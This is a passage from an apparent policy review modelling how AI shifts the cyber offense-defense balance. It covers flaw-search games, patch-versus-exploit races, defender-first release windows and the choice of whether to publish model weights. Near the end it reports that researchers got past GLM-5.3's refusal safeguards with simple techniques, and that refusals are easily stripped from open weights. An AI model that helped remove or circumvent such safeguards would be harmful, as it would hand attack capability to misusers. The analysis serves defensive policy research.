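Several critics doubt that attackers and defenders settle into an equilibrium. Ben Stewart, replying to Tabarrok, noted that castles favoured defenders until cannons could knock them down, and that many historians think machine guns and barbed wire favoured defenders again in the First World War. That war was also extremely deadly. Deaths depend on how often and how long people fight, as well as on who has the advantage, so a steady number of deaths over time could hide large swings in the balance.

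Cullen (2024), in *Thoughts on “The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes”*, suggests measuring the balance by territory. Russia, Canada, China and the United States now control about 30% of the world's land, while the four most powerful groups of 100,000 years ago almost certainly controlled far less than 1%. By this measure, the balance has been shifting towards conquerors for a very long time. Cullen also points out that the worst wars have become deadlier. Before 1600, no war on the chart Cullen discusses killed more than 100 in every 100,000 people, but several have done so in each century since. A commenter offered a less gloomy reading, that countries once fought their destructive wars at different times and now fight them at the same time.

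An essay from The Course Correct goes further, arguing that there is no single balance to measure. In its example, a country would have to spend three times as much as its mountainous neighbour to seize half of the neighbour's territory, but would only have to match the neighbour's spending to seize all of it, because the defenders would be spread too thin. The balance depends on who is attacking whom and what they want. In hacking, banks might be getting safer while small hospitals become easier to attack, and a national total could stay flat.

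These objections weaken the argument, because the balance may have shifted more than Tabarrok's charts suggest. Still, computers became vastly more powerful without criminals overrunning the internet, which is some reason to doubt predictions of sudden collapse, at least for ordinary crime.

### Prices and investment

*A Theory of Equilibrium in the Offense-Defense Balance* (Tabarrok, 2024) gives a more general reason for stability. The economist Tom Cunningham summarizes it using the example of killer drones. If they existed, people would go outside less, so it would be a mistake to estimate deaths by assuming people would behave as they do now.

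The argument is that when a new weapon threatens a valuable target, the target's owner will pay for any countermeasure that costs less than the expected loss. The more valuable the target, the more countermeasures are worth paying for. The expected loss without any adaptation is therefore an upper limit on what the weapon costs the defender, and the actual cost will usually be lower. For example, if $10,000 worth of drones can sink a $10 billion aircraft carrier, the navy will pay to stop the drones as long as that costs less than the carriers are worth.

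This is a good argument against forecasts in which only the attackers adapt. But it doesn't guarantee a good outcome for defenders, because a countermeasure that costs less than the loss may still be expensive, or may not exist. If an attack threatens a clinic with a loss of $1 million and protection costs $900,000, the clinic saves $100,000 by adapting but is still much worse off than before the attack became possible. If protection costs $1.2 million, the clinic does better to accept the risk. Both outcomes are equilibria. Pessimists dispute that defenders can afford to adapt, so an argument that assumes they can doesn't answer them.

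The owner also has to know about the threat, have the money in time, and bear the loss from an attack. A software company that loses nothing when its customers are robbed has much less reason to pay for defense.

### Getting there

Even if a tolerable equilibrium exists, reaching it can be slow and unpleasant. A commenter on Tabarrok's first essay, johnburidan, asked how long it would take, which equilibrium would result and what mischief would happen in the meantime. He estimated that better logistics had kept the Mongols ahead of their enemies for 60 years. Cullen adds that a later return to balance does not help a society that was conquered while attackers briefly had the advantage.

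Bono (2026), in *The Adversarial Discount*, gives this problem a mathematical form. An attacker and a defender each choose how much to invest in AI, and the chance of a breach is

*q* = *q*₀*h* / (*q*₀*h* + (1 − *q*₀)(1 + *δds*))

Here *q*₀ is the chance of a breach before either side uses AI, *h* is the factor by which AI strengthens the attack, *d* is the defender's investment, *s* scales the effect of that investment, and *δ* is how effective it remains after the attacker has worked on evading it. If *q*₀ is 10% and AI doubles the strength of the attack, the defender can keep the chance of a breach at 10% by investing until *δds* equals 1. If the attacker then learns to evade half of that defence, the chance rises to about 13%. So the more a defender has invested, the more an attacker gains from learning to evade the defence.

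Bono proves that there is at most one equilibrium in which both sides invest, provided that evasion doesn't wear down defences too fast. If there is only one equilibrium, both sides move towards it from any starting point, under mild conditions. Attackers eventually give up on AI if evasion is difficult, but if it is easy, both sides keep spending heavily indefinitely, which Bono calls a costly steady state. A defender who delays investing reaches the same equilibrium as one who starts early, but suffers more breaches on the way.

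If evasion wears down defences exponentially, there can be several equilibria. Bono sets this case aside, but it should worry people most, because a temporary shock could leave both sides in a worse equilibrium permanently. There could be other tipping points. For example, a company that goes bankrupt after an attack can't raise its security budget. Similarly, foxes may eat the last rabbit in a small enclosure, though they rarely do in a large forest, where they go hungry first and the surviving rabbits can hide.

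In *Anthropic Mythos*, Blank (2026) argues that defenders currently have no stable equilibrium to return to, because AI attack tools keep improving exponentially. A single large improvement in defence would soon be out of date, so defenders would have to improve as fast as attackers. He still hopes that AI-driven defences will eventually create a new equilibrium, so his disagreement with Carlini and colleagues is mostly about what happens before then.

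### Holes, guards and forgeries

In a 2025 draft, which he describes as very loose by the standards of economic theory, Cunningham tries to work out which side gains when both get better AI. His answer depends on the kind of contest.

Two of his cases are about finding security holes. If the defender can fix the holes it finds, as with bugs in a program, better tools on both sides favour the defender because the holes eventually run out. But sometimes the defender can only monitor a hole, as when a factory can't update an old machine without stopping production. Better tools then reveal more holes than the defender can monitor, which favours the attacker.

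The other two cases involve forgery. In the first, an inspector can check the quality of the thing itself, as a buyer can with a bale of wool. A better test then favours the inspector, and a perfect one catches every fake. In the second, the answer depends on something outside the thing being inspected, such as whether a colleague really sent an email. A forger who has the same test as the inspector can then keep revising the message until it passes. Open weights make this easier, because the owner of a closed detector can limit how often a stranger uses it. Cunningham therefore guesses that AI will help defenders protect servers and help attackers with tailored phishing.

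Cunningham also sketches a game in which an attacker and a defender search a system for its one hole, both starting with the most likely places. The attacker wins only by finding the hole when the defender has not. The two sides can't both settle on a fixed amount of searching. If the defender always searched more than the attacker, the attacker would never win and would stop. The defender could then save money by searching less, and the attacker would come back. Cunningham conjectures that in equilibrium the defender always searches the same amount, while the attacker attacks only some of the time.

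The conjecture can be illustrated with invented numbers. Suppose the hole is worth $1,000 to the attacker and would cost the defender the same, and spending *c* dollars finds it with probability 1 − *e*^(−*c*/250). The attacker spends $347 each time he attacks, which gives him a 75% chance of finding the hole. The defender spends $129, for a 40% chance. The attacker therefore wins about 35% of the time when he attacks and earns $347 on average, so he only breaks even, like the phishers. He attacks in about 42% of rounds and succeeds in about 15% of all rounds. If AI halves the cost of searching for both sides, he succeeds in only about 8% of all rounds. This improvement depends on the starting point. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, find that growing investment on both sides favours attackers as long as investment is low.

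The improvement also depends on the number of holes being limited. In *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*, Majumdar and Chavan (2026) prove that defenders of AI systems will eventually block all *N* possible attacks if they have at least a chance *ε* of discovering each unblocked attack in every round, and if their repairs work and last. This takes at most *N*/*ε* rounds on average. With 1,000 attacks and a 1% chance of discovering each one per round, 991 rounds are enough to be 95% sure of having blocked them all.

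If new attacks keep becoming possible, defenders can eventually block each one, but at least one may always be open. Ordinary software has the same problem because programmers keep adding code. Defenders will run out of vulnerabilities to fix only if they fix them faster than programmers, who now also use AI, introduce new ones.

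## How the contest changes when both sides grow stronger

Suppose a bank and a gang trying to rob it both double their investment in hacking tools. The ratio of their investments stays the same, but the gang's chance of getting in may rise or fall. In *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe work out when each happens. Their analysis is relevant to open-weight models because a release strengthens both attackers and defenders.

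### Contest success functions

A contest success function gives the result that an attacker can expect for any pair of efforts by the two sides:

E[*S*] = *F*(*A*, *D*)

*A* is the attacker's investment, *D* is the defender's, *S* measures how well the attack goes, and E[*S*] is the average value of *S*. *S* could be the territory an army captures or the number of secret flaws a hacker collects. The investments can be measured in money or in capability. If they are measured in capability, a better tool counts as a larger investment even if nobody spends more.

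Older definitions treated the offense-defense balance as a fixed ratio. If an attacker needs $3 million to beat a defender who has spent $1 million, the balance is 3 to 1. This assumes that $300 million would also be just enough to beat $100 million. Garfinkel and Dafoe drop that assumption. They raise both sides' investments, keep the ratio between them constant, and see whether the attacker does better or worse. In their two main models, the attacker does better at first and then worse as investments grow, which they call offensive-then-defensive scaling.

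### Armies and software flaws

Their first model is of an invasion. The defender doesn't know where the attacker will strike, so it spreads its army evenly over *N* points along the border. The attacker packs as many troops as it usefully can into a few points. At each of these, it loses *B* soldiers for every defender it meets, and any soldiers left break through.

Garfinkel and Dafoe illustrate this with 10 points and a *B* of 2, measuring troops in units of the most that can usefully fight at one point. If each army has 1 unit, the defender has 0.1 units at each point. The attacker sends its whole unit to one point, loses 0.2 and gets 0.8 through. With 3 units each, the attacker sends 1 unit to each of three points, loses 0.6 at each and gets 1.2 through in total. With 5 units each, the defender has 0.5 at each point, which is just enough to stop a full-strength attack, so nothing gets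 through. The attacker benefits from larger armies only while parts of the border are still thinly defended.

The second model concerns zero-days. A program has *N* flaws, and one unit of effort finds one of them on average. The two sides search independently, and nobody adds new flaws in the meantime. A flaw that both sides find is useless to the attacker, because the defender fixes it. The attacker finds *A* flaws, of which the defender has missed a share of (*N* − *D*)/*N*, so as long as neither side has found everything,

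E[*S*] = *A* × (*N* − *D*)/*N*

When there are 10 flaws and each side puts in 1 unit of effort, the attacker can expect 0.9 zero-days. That number rises to 2.5 when each side puts in 5 units, then falls to 0.9 at 9 units and zero at 10. To expect one zero-day, the attacker needs only 2 units against a defender who puts in 5, but 10 units against a defender who puts in 9.

Four conditions are together enough to produce this pattern:

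1. A point that the defender covers fully is safe.
2. With enough investment, the defender can cover every point.
3. At some lower level of investment, the attacker is likely to find a gap.
4. The attack as a whole achieves something if any point gives way, and nothing if all of them hold.

Missile defence probably fails the second condition. If a ship fires one interceptor at each incoming missile and each interceptor works 90% of the time, ten missiles will score one hit on average and a hundred will score ten. The ship can't solve this by firing far more interceptors, because they would get in each other's way, so more investment on both sides favours the attacker.

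Garfinkel and Dafoe leave phishing to future work, and it fits neither pattern neatly. Lohn and Jackson (2022), in *Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields*, model a gang that emails people at one organisation and wins if somebody clicks before any person or filter raises the alarm. More emails bring more clicks but also more alarms. With ordinary emails, the gang does best by sending 26, which gives it a 28% chance of winning. If AI makes each email as convincing as one a person has tailored to its victim, the gang's chance rises to 84% with only nine emails. If the filter also improves, from catching 1% of such emails to 25%, the chance falls back to 28%. Lohn and Jackson admit 25% may be optimistic. Their result also covers only one organisation, and a gang with a language model can write to thousands.

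### An illustration with 20 flaws

The zero-day model gives an average number of flaws, but an attacker may need only one. As a simplified illustration, suppose a program has 20 flaws and each side independently finds each flaw with probability *p*. The attacker succeeds if it finds at least one flaw that the defender missed. For any single flaw the chance of this is *p*(1 − *p*), so the chance that it happens at least once is

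1 − (1 − *p*(1 − *p*))²⁰

The last column of the table shows a program with layers of protection, where the attacker needs three such flaws to get in.

| Chance that each side finds a given flaw | Attacker succeeds if it needs one flaw | Attacker succeeds if it needs three |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 18% | 0.1% |
| 10% | 85% | 27% |
| 50% | 99.7% | 91% |
| 90% | 85% | 27% |
| 99% | 18% | 0.1% |

The attacker has the most unfixed flaws to exploit when both sides are moderately good at searching. Each side then finds about ten flaws, but only about five are the same, so about five of the attacker's are still open. The attacker has fewer when both sides search badly, because it finds almost none of the many flaws the defender missed, and when both search very well, because the defender has already fixed the flaws it finds.

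The middle range of *p*, where the attacker is likely to succeed, is wide. If the attacker needs only one flaw, both sides have to find about 96.5% of the flaws before its chance of success drops below half. A new model that raised *p* from 10% to 50%, or even from 1% to 90%, would therefore make this program less safe, although further progress would eventually make it safe. Knowing only that both sides have improved by the same amount isn't enough to determine whether further improvement would raise or lower the attacker's chance.

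### When the assumptions fail

The optimistic end of the curve depends on several assumptions. The next table changes them one at a time, starting from the program in which both sides find 99% of the flaws and the attacker needs only one.

| Change | Attacker's chance |
|---|---|
| None | 18% |
| The program has 200 flaws instead of 20 | 86% |
| The attacker has a weaker tool and finds only 50% of the flaws | 10% |
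| The defender installs only nine in ten of its fixes | 90% |
| The defender searches half as hard and finds 90% of the flaws | 88% |
| Ten attackers search independently instead of one | 18% |

#### A limited stock of flaws

AI writes a growing share of new code, so the number of flaws doesn't stay at 20. If a program grows tenfold and its new code is as faulty as the old, it will have 200 flaws. The defender will find about 198 of them, but the attacker will still have an 86% chance of finding one that is open. An attacker who needs to break into only one of ten separate 20-flaw programs has the same chance.

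Searchers may take a very long time to find all the flaws in a program, even if it never changes. Lohn and Jackson describe the number of flaws found per week as *C* × *t*^(−*α*), where *C* is the number found in the first week, *t* is the number of weeks spent searching, and *α* measures how quickly the rate falls. Earlier experiments put *α* between 2 and 4 for simple fuzzers, which find almost nothing new after a few months. For people hunting bugs for rewards, it was about 0.4. If they find 6 flaws a week at first, they still find more than one a week after a year and about one every two weeks after ten years. The number of flaws must be finite, but AI that searches as inventively as people could keep finding new ones for both sides for years.

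*A Queueing-Theoretic Framework for Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (Yun, Etcibasi and colleagues, 2026) models flaws as a queue. New flaws keep arriving, and each leaves when somebody fixes or exploits it. In one example, 5 flaws arrive per unit of time, the defender can fix at most 2.5, and attackers exploit about 2.1. If AI makes arrivals, attacks and repairs all four times as fast, attackers exploit about 8.2 in the same unit of time. If only arrivals and attacks speed up that much, they exploit about 13.2.

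The total rises from 2.1 to 8.2 because Yun and colleagues assume that AI also quadruples the number of new flaws. The share that attackers exploit stays at 41%. Spare capacity seems to matter more than speed. In another of their examples, attackers still exploited about 7 in 100 flaws when the defender could fix as many as arrived, but only 0.3 in 100 when the defender could fix twice as many.

*Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (Cosandal, Etcibasi and colleagues, 2026) adds that attackers attract other attackers, so a flaw becomes more dangerous the longer it stays open. If the number of people attacking a flaw grows by 10% a day, the defender has to discover flaws within ten days on average and get them through the repair queue within another ten days on average. If either step is slower, the expected number of attacks per flaw becomes infinite. In one example, AI strengthens both sides by the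 same factor, but the expected number of attacks still becomes infinite because discovery doesn't keep up with the attackers, even though repair does. A defender with a fixed budget does best to balance discovery and repair.

The infinity comes from rare flaws that stay open for a very long time while the number of attackers grows without limit, which cannot happen in reality. Cosandal and colleagues also study a version in which attackers lose interest over time. In practice, a defender held back by slow discovery of flaws may gain little from buying an AI tool that writes fixes.

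Defenders can also reduce the number of flaws in software by rewriting programs so that whole classes of flaws become impossible, or by proving mathematically that a component behaves as intended. Only a few small pieces of software had such proofs in 2025.

#### Equal tools

Attackers who depend on open-weight models may have weaker tools than defenders who can also pay for the best closed ones. At this end of the curve, that advantage helps defenders less than one might expect. Halving the share of flaws the attacker finds only roughly halves its chance of success, because the few flaws the defender has missed affect that chance much more than how well the attacker searches.

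Using the same model could also help the defender, because both sides may then tend to find the same flaws. Suppose a program has 20 flaws, each side has a 50% chance of finding each one, and the attacker needs just one that the defender missed. If the two searches are independent, the attacker succeeds 99.7% of the time. If the attacker has only a 10% chance of finding each flaw that the defender missed, this falls to 64%. Garfinkel and Dafoe also find that such overlap favours the defender, and they suggest that automated tools may overlap more than human searchers do. Open weights make overlap easier to achieve because a defender can run the model that an attacker has probably downloaded. But the attacker can fine-tune its copy or run it for longer, so the two sides may still find different flaws.

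#### Fixes that reach users

Finding a flaw protects nobody until the people who run the program install the fix. In the illustration, leaving one fix in ten uninstalled raises the attacker's chance from 18% to 90%, which eliminates nearly all of the defender's gain from searching well.

Lohn and Jackson cite data showing that, for about half of software flaws, it took around 100 days for half of the affected systems to get the fix. Combining this with data on how quickly people write attack code for flaws that become public before a fix exists, they calculate that the share of systems open to attack through such a flaw peaks at 41% after 55 days and is still 8.5% after a year. Writing fixes instantly would reduce this exposure only a little, because most of the delay comes from installing them, but writing attack code instantly would increase it greatly. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*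 gives a 2017 estimate that specialists took about three weeks on average to write attack code, and it expects AI to ease the shortage of such specialists.

Average repair times also don't show how long the slowest repairs take. Yun and colleagues examined 4,410 flaws in 260 open-source projects and found that very long repair times were much more common than a bell-shaped or exponential distribution would predict.

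#### Equal effort

Defenders may have the same tools as attackers but use them less. In the illustration, if each unit of effort finds the same share of the remaining flaws, a search that finds 99% of flaws at full effort finds 90% at half effort, which raises the attacker's chance to 88%.

AI can waste defenders' time. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026) describes language models that take seconds to produce plausible but false bug reports that experts then spend hours or days checking. It also cites research on attackers who hide new flaws in code they offer to a project as improvements. According to estimates from that research, attacking costs about a thousandth as much as defending, and automated defences detect only around 62% of the attempts.

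Garfinkel and Dafoe count everyone with an interest in fixing a program as a single defender. For a widely used web browser, this includes its maker, security companies and many outside researchers, who together may search much harder for flaws than any attacker. But a program that one hospital commissioned ten years ago may have nobody maintaining it.

#### One attacker or many

Extra attackers make little difference when everyone searches well. One attacker who finds 99% of the flaws has already found nearly everything the defender missed, so nine more add almost nothing. But if each searcher finds only 1% of the flaws, ten attackers together have an 86% chance of finding at least one that the defender missed, compared with 18% for a single attacker. The effect of a freely downloadable model that brings in many new but unskilled attackers therefore depends on how thoroughly defenders have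 already searched.

### Why there may be no single answer

Finding flaws is only one part of hacking. In *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025), Andrew Lohn, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), collected nine arguments that attackers have the advantage and nine that defenders do, and asked how better AI would change them. He calls his assessments preliminary.

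Several arguments for defenders rest on their control over their own systems. They can require a person's approval before anything encrypts or deletes important files, which takes away much of an AI attacker's speed. They can also run a large model on powerful servers, while an intruder inside their network has to use a small model or exchange data with a larger one outside, and either could reveal the intrusion. If expert-level AI became widely available, small organisations could set up their defences as well as large companies do, and might become harder targets because they have less to protect.

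Arguments that favor attackers include their freedom to pick weak victims, their greater tolerance of failure, and their need for only one success. Lohn illustrates the last with a defender's AI that blocks a million methods of attack and an attacker's weaker AI that knows only a thousand. If the two AIs search at random, the attacker needs just one method that isn't among the million, but if the defender's AI finds everything the attacker's AI finds, none of the attacker's methods work.

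When defences are layered, more frequent attacks can help both sides. An attacker has to get past every layer without being noticed. AI lets attackers try more often, but each failed attempt may reveal their methods. CSET's *Anthropic’s AI Attack Threatens the Strategy at the Foundation of Cybersecurity* (2025), which summarises a later article by Lohn, warns, however, that layered defence could break down against attackers who adapt and operate on a large scale.

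Lohn (2025), in *Anticipating AI’s Impact on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, concludes that there is no single answer to whether AI will favour attack or defence. If AI made everything in hacking and security much cheaper, defenders would save more because they spend more, but attackers could use their savings to launch more attacks. Those attacks might steal more data while causing fewer or shorter breakdowns of essential systems, so whether defence had improved would depend on which outcome someone cares about.

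Lohn thinks defenders could gain more than attackers, provided AI does the defenders' routine work reliably and they keep up with the discovery of new flaws and methods. Both conditions are demanding, and in the models above, the second seems harder to meet while the stock of flaws keeps growing.

*Tipping the Scales* (2025), from the American security think tank CNAS, warns of a greater danger that AI will help attackers more than defenders, partly because the most capable models are becoming more expensive to run. This could burden defenders more, since they must search all their systems while an attacker can pick one part. An essay in Lawfare predicts that automation will favour defenders most in large, wealthy organisations, partly because their networks produce more data from which AI can learn. A hospital with an old network and two IT staff would probably benefit less because it lacks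 both the data and the money.

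## Whether giving defenders a model first helps

A developer whose new model would help attackers as much as defenders can still give defenders a head start through a defender-first window, a period in which selected defenders have the model before its developer releases it to everyone. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025) describes a developer that gives vetted security researchers and open-source programmers early access to an AI agent for finding flaws. Anthropic did much the same in April 2026 with Project Glasswing, which gave about 50 organisations early access to Claude Mythos Preview.

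Software companies already rely on a similar head start. Someone who discovers a flaw usually tells the program's maker privately and waits 90 days before publishing it, so that the maker can fix it first. This works only if attackers don't find the flaw before it is fixed, and if users install the patch before attackers can turn it into an attack. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI undermines both conditions, because attackers with a good model can easily find the same flaw or work backwards from the patch within hours. If keeping flaws secret no longer gives defenders enough time, they need a better model than the attackers have.

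### A race between patch and exploit

Landolt and colleagues treat the release as a game in which the developer moves first by choosing how many weeks to keep a new model from attackers. If the developer chooses zero, both sides get the model at the same time. If it never releases the model, both sides keep the previous one. With any delay in between, defenders use the new model and attackers use the old one until the delay ends.

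An attacker and a defender then work on the same few flaws for 48 weeks. Each week, each side attempts one step on one flaw, with a chance of success that depends on its model. The defender must find the flaw, write a patch, test it and ship it, after which users take about nine weeks to install it. The attacker must find the flaw and write an exploit, a program that takes advantage of the flaw. The attacker can then strike every week, but does less damage as more users install the patch. The attacker can also wait for the patch and compare the patched program with the old version, which often reveals the flaw.

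A step that succeeds 25% of the time takes four weeks on average. Adding up the steps for a single flaw, and ignoring the route through the patch, gives these average times:

| Who has which model | Attacker has an exploit after | Defender ships a patch after |
|---|---|---|
| Both have GPT-4o | 39 weeks | 35 weeks |
| Both have Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 weeks | 13 weeks |
| Both have Mythos Preview | 7 weeks | 10 weeks |
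| Defender has Mythos Preview, attacker has Opus 4.6 | 12 weeks | 10 weeks |

When both sides move from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview, the defender ships the patch about three weeks sooner, but the attacker has the exploit ready more than four weeks sooner. If only the defender gets the better model, the patch usually comes out before the exploit.

The result is the same in the full game. When both sides move from GPT-4o to Mythos Preview, the attack frequency rises from 0.27 to 0.34 per week, while the defender's welfare barely changes, from −13.79 to −13.22. Welfare is minus the sum of the damage from attacks and a small penalty for the defender's work. One unit is the damage from a week's attack on users who have not installed any patch. Better models lead to more attacks, but patches also arrive sooner, so the average attack reaches fewer unprotected users. Landolt and colleagues call this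 a Red Queen race. If the defender has Mythos Preview and the attacker only Opus 4.6, welfare improves to −9.47 and the attack frequency falls to 0.26.

The defender's longer pipeline doesn't fully explain the attacker's advantage, though Landolt and colleagues blame it, because at the rates they use for GPT-4o the defender ships a patch slightly before the attacker is ready. The advantage also depends on which steps AI speeds up. Between GPT-4o and Mythos Preview, the weekly chance of writing a working exploit rises more than sixfold, from 4% to 26%, while the chances of writing and of testing a patch only roughly triple. Landolt and colleagues find that these two defensive steps affect the outcome more than any others. A model that improved mainly at testing patches might therefore help defenders even if attackers got it on the same day.

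### Where the 168 days come from

Delaying release has a cost for the developer, such as lost sales, which Landolt and colleagues set at 0.05 units a week. At that cost, the best window for the step from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview is 24 weeks with two flaws, but only 12 weeks with one. The 24-week window costs the developer 1.2 and improves the defender's welfare by 3.48 compared with immediate release. That is nearly as much as the 3.75 gained when the attacker has only the old model.

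Landolt and colleagues assumed a value for the cost of waiting, because developers don't publish data on it. They tried many values and picked one from the range in which the best choice is a window of limited length. A higher cost would shorten the window. They say their calculation supports a strategy, not a precise duration.

A language model, GPT-5.1, estimated the success rates, which weren't measured either. It played five experts, including a malware specialist, a threat analyst and a compliance officer. Each "expert" read published test results and the developers' own reports on their models, then estimated how often each model would complete each step in a week. Landolt and colleagues used the averages.

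To test how much the estimates affect the results, they drew 150 random sets of rates for each step from one model to the next, based on how far the panel's answers differed. Giving defenders a window was the best choice in 80% to 95% of the draws, depending on the pair of models, and most often for Mythos Preview. For the much smaller step from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6, the window prevented only 14% of attacks, and in some draws the best window was as short as two weeks. The test only covers disagreement within the panel and can't detect a mistake that GPT-5.1 makes in all five roles, so the true uncertainty is probably larger.

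The game also favours the attacker by assuming he wants only to do damage, whereas a real attacker would also consider his costs and attack less. Another simplification favours the defender, who can see exactly how far the attacker has got with each flaw, which no real defender can. The game also has only one defender, so it can't show which defenders an early-access window would leave out.

### Attackers who can get a substitute

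Landolt and colleagues assume that one developer decides which model attackers can use. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, drops this assumption. Skilled attackers, such as state agencies or organised criminal groups, might steal the weights, distil the model through its hosted service, buy access from an intermediary or download a comparable foreign model. A small organisation that only wants to protect itself often has none of these options. Keeping a model private could therefore delay defenders more than the attackers it is meant to stop.

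Commey describes this with the rates at which skilled attackers (λ_S) and defenders (λ_D) obtain an adequate substitute while the model is restricted. The average wait is one divided by the rate. In Commey's baseline, λ_S is 0.95 per year and λ_D is 0.70, so attackers wait about 13 months on average and defenders about 17. These values are illustrations, not estimates. If attackers have several independent routes to a substitute, the rates add up, so each new route shortens the average wait.

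Restriction gives skilled attackers more time with the capability than defenders exactly when

λ_S > λ_D

Commey gives later years less weight, using a discount rate *ρ*. A group's expected time with a substitute is then λ/(*ρ*(λ + *ρ*)), which grows with λ. With the baseline rates and a *ρ* of 0.35, this is about 2.1 discounted years for attackers and 1.9 for defenders.

A regulator may care more about who gains from a release by a particular date. After *t* years of restriction, the chance that a group still has no substitute is *e*^(−λ*t*). An immediate release would have raised the group's chance of having such a model by the same amount. With the baseline rates, the increase after one year is 39 percentage points for skilled attackers, 50 for defenders, and almost 100 for opportunists, who rarely have any other way to get such a model. The same release can therefore narrow the gap between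 skilled attackers and defenders while giving many less skilled attackers a model they could not otherwise have had.

Release can also add more for attackers than for defenders. If λ_S is 0.2 and λ_D is 1.5, release adds 82% for attackers and 22% for defenders after a year, because most defenders would have found a substitute anyway. Even if attackers find substitutes faster, they may gain more from release if the model is much more useful for attack than for defence.

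Commey does not treat λ_S > λ_D as a reason to publish. In a simplified version of the calculation, faster substitution by attackers always makes release look better relative to control. But if casual misuse or a permanent loss of control is harmful enough, control remains the better choice however fast attackers substitute. The case for control is weakest against a state that already has an equivalent model. Restriction doesn't reduce what that state can do, so it has to be justified by the other attackers it stops.

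### The chance that defenders finish in time

A defender-first window works only if the selected defenders get protection in place soon enough. Let μ be the rate at which they do so, λ the attackers' rate λ_S, and τ the length of the window in years. The chance that defenders finish before attackers find a substitute and before the public release is

μ/(μ+λ) · (1 − *e*^(−(μ+λ)τ))

The fraction is the chance that defenders would win a race with no time limit. The part in brackets is the chance that at least one side finishes before the window closes.

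In Commey's example, defenders need two years on average (μ = 0.5), attackers need three months (λ = 4), and the window lasts one year. The window then succeeds only about 11% of the time. Making it longer hardly helps, because even a window that never closed would succeed only 11.1% of the time.

The table compares this example with Commey's baseline and with a case in which both sides are equally fast.

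| Defenders' average time | Attackers' average time | Two-week window | 24-week window | One-year window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 5 months | About 13 months | 9% | 58% | 70% |
| About 5 months | About 5 months | 9% | 45% | 50% |
| 2 years | 3 months | 2% | 10% | 11% |

A very short window does little in any of these cases. In August 2026 Z.ai said it would hold back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws. According to Axios, the company wanted the time to test and strengthen its own safety controls. The delay may have been worthwhile for that purpose, but defenders who need months to install fixes could not have done much in two weeks.

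The formula assumes that attackers who haven't yet found a substitute are as likely to find one in the fortieth week as in the first. This seems reasonable for theft, which could happen at any time. It fits open-weight releases less well, since a rival developer usually needs months to catch up. Suppose a substitute appears exactly five months after the window opens and defenders need five months on average. Defenders then finish first in 63% of cases, compared with 50% under the formula if the window has no end date.

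Commey also assumes that attackers and defenders find substitutes independently. But when a rival publishes its weights, attackers and excluded defenders can download them on the same day. The outcome then depends on who can put the model to use sooner.

The number of defenders who take part also matters. The formula treats them as a single group that finishes all at once, and Commey handles their coverage separately. In June 2026 Anthropic added about 150 organisations to its original 50, but Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will probably need such capabilities. A small group can still protect many people if it maintains widely used software. Commey suggests tying the end of a window to milestones, such as tested patches and the share of important software covered, because reaching a calendar date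 doesn't show that anyone is safer.

### Four ways to release a model

Commey compares four policies. The developer can keep the model on its own servers and control access, give defenders access for a period before publishing the weights, publish at once with safeguards trained in, or publish at once with minimal restrictions. Commey scores each policy by its benefits minus its harms, including a one-time penalty for losses that can't be undone once the weights are public.

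With the baseline values, a window of 1.72 years scores −1.067, slightly better than immediate release with safeguards at −1.112. Controlled access scores −1.459 and minimal restrictions −1.955. Commey advises against treating 1.72 years as a recommendation because it is close to the two-year maximum the calculation allows.

Commey varied thirteen of these values together in 2,048 combinations to test how much the ranking depends on them, then repeated the test with narrower and wider ranges. The table shows how often each policy ranked first.

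| Policy | Reference ranges | Wide ranges |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate release with safeguards | 43.6% | 33.4% |
| Defender-first window, then release | 31.3% | 23.7% |
| Controlled access | 18.3% | 32.3% |
| Immediate release with minimal restrictions | 6.8% | 10.6% |

With the narrow ranges, controlled access came first in only 7.7% of combinations and minimal restrictions in 0.5%. Controlled access can therefore look like a fringe choice or a joint favourite, depending on which values the analyst considers. The percentages are shares of combinations, not probabilities that a policy is right, because nobody knows which combinations resemble the real world.

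Casual misuse had one of the largest effects. Controlled access won 2.5% of the quarter of combinations with the least casual misuse and 38.2% of the quarter with the most. How quickly attackers find substitutes mattered less. Controlled access won 25.3% of combinations where they were slowest and 12.9% where they were fastest. Of the window's 642 wins, 118 were by less than 0.01, which is practically a tie.

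Commey assumes throughout that open policies have larger everyday benefits, such as privacy and competition, which favours openness. The analysis varies the size of this advantage but never how the policies rank on these benefits. Controlled access won 31.5% of combinations when the advantage was smallest and only 6.5% when it was largest. The 31.5% figure is more credible if hosted models provide most of the same benefits.

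### Why removable safeguards can still help

Commey argues that training a model to refuse is worthwhile even though anyone who holds the weights can remove the refusals, because safeguards don't have to stop everyone. A skilled attacker will remove them in an afternoon, but someone who asks for help with a scam on impulse has to learn that modified versions exist, find one that will run on their computer and set it up, and some people will give up.

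Safeguards also hinder legitimate work, because a model that refuses to write attack code may refuse a security tester too. In Commey's baseline, they deter 62% of casual misuse and reduce defenders' gains from the model by 13%. Suppose casual misuse would otherwise do $10 million of damage a year and defenders' use of the model prevents $30 million. The safeguards then prevent $6.2 million of damage from misuse but lose $3.9 million of protection, so they are worth having. If defenders' use prevented $50 million, the lost protection would rise to $6.5 million and the safeguards would do slightly more harm than good, leaving aside any other differences between the two releases.

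The 62% is an assumption and could be much too high, since versions without refusals are already easy to download. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time with simple techniques that did not work on Claude models with their safeguards in place. They work for Anthropic, which competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai. Their test also measures how often attempts to get past a refusal succeed, while deterrence depends on how many people never try.

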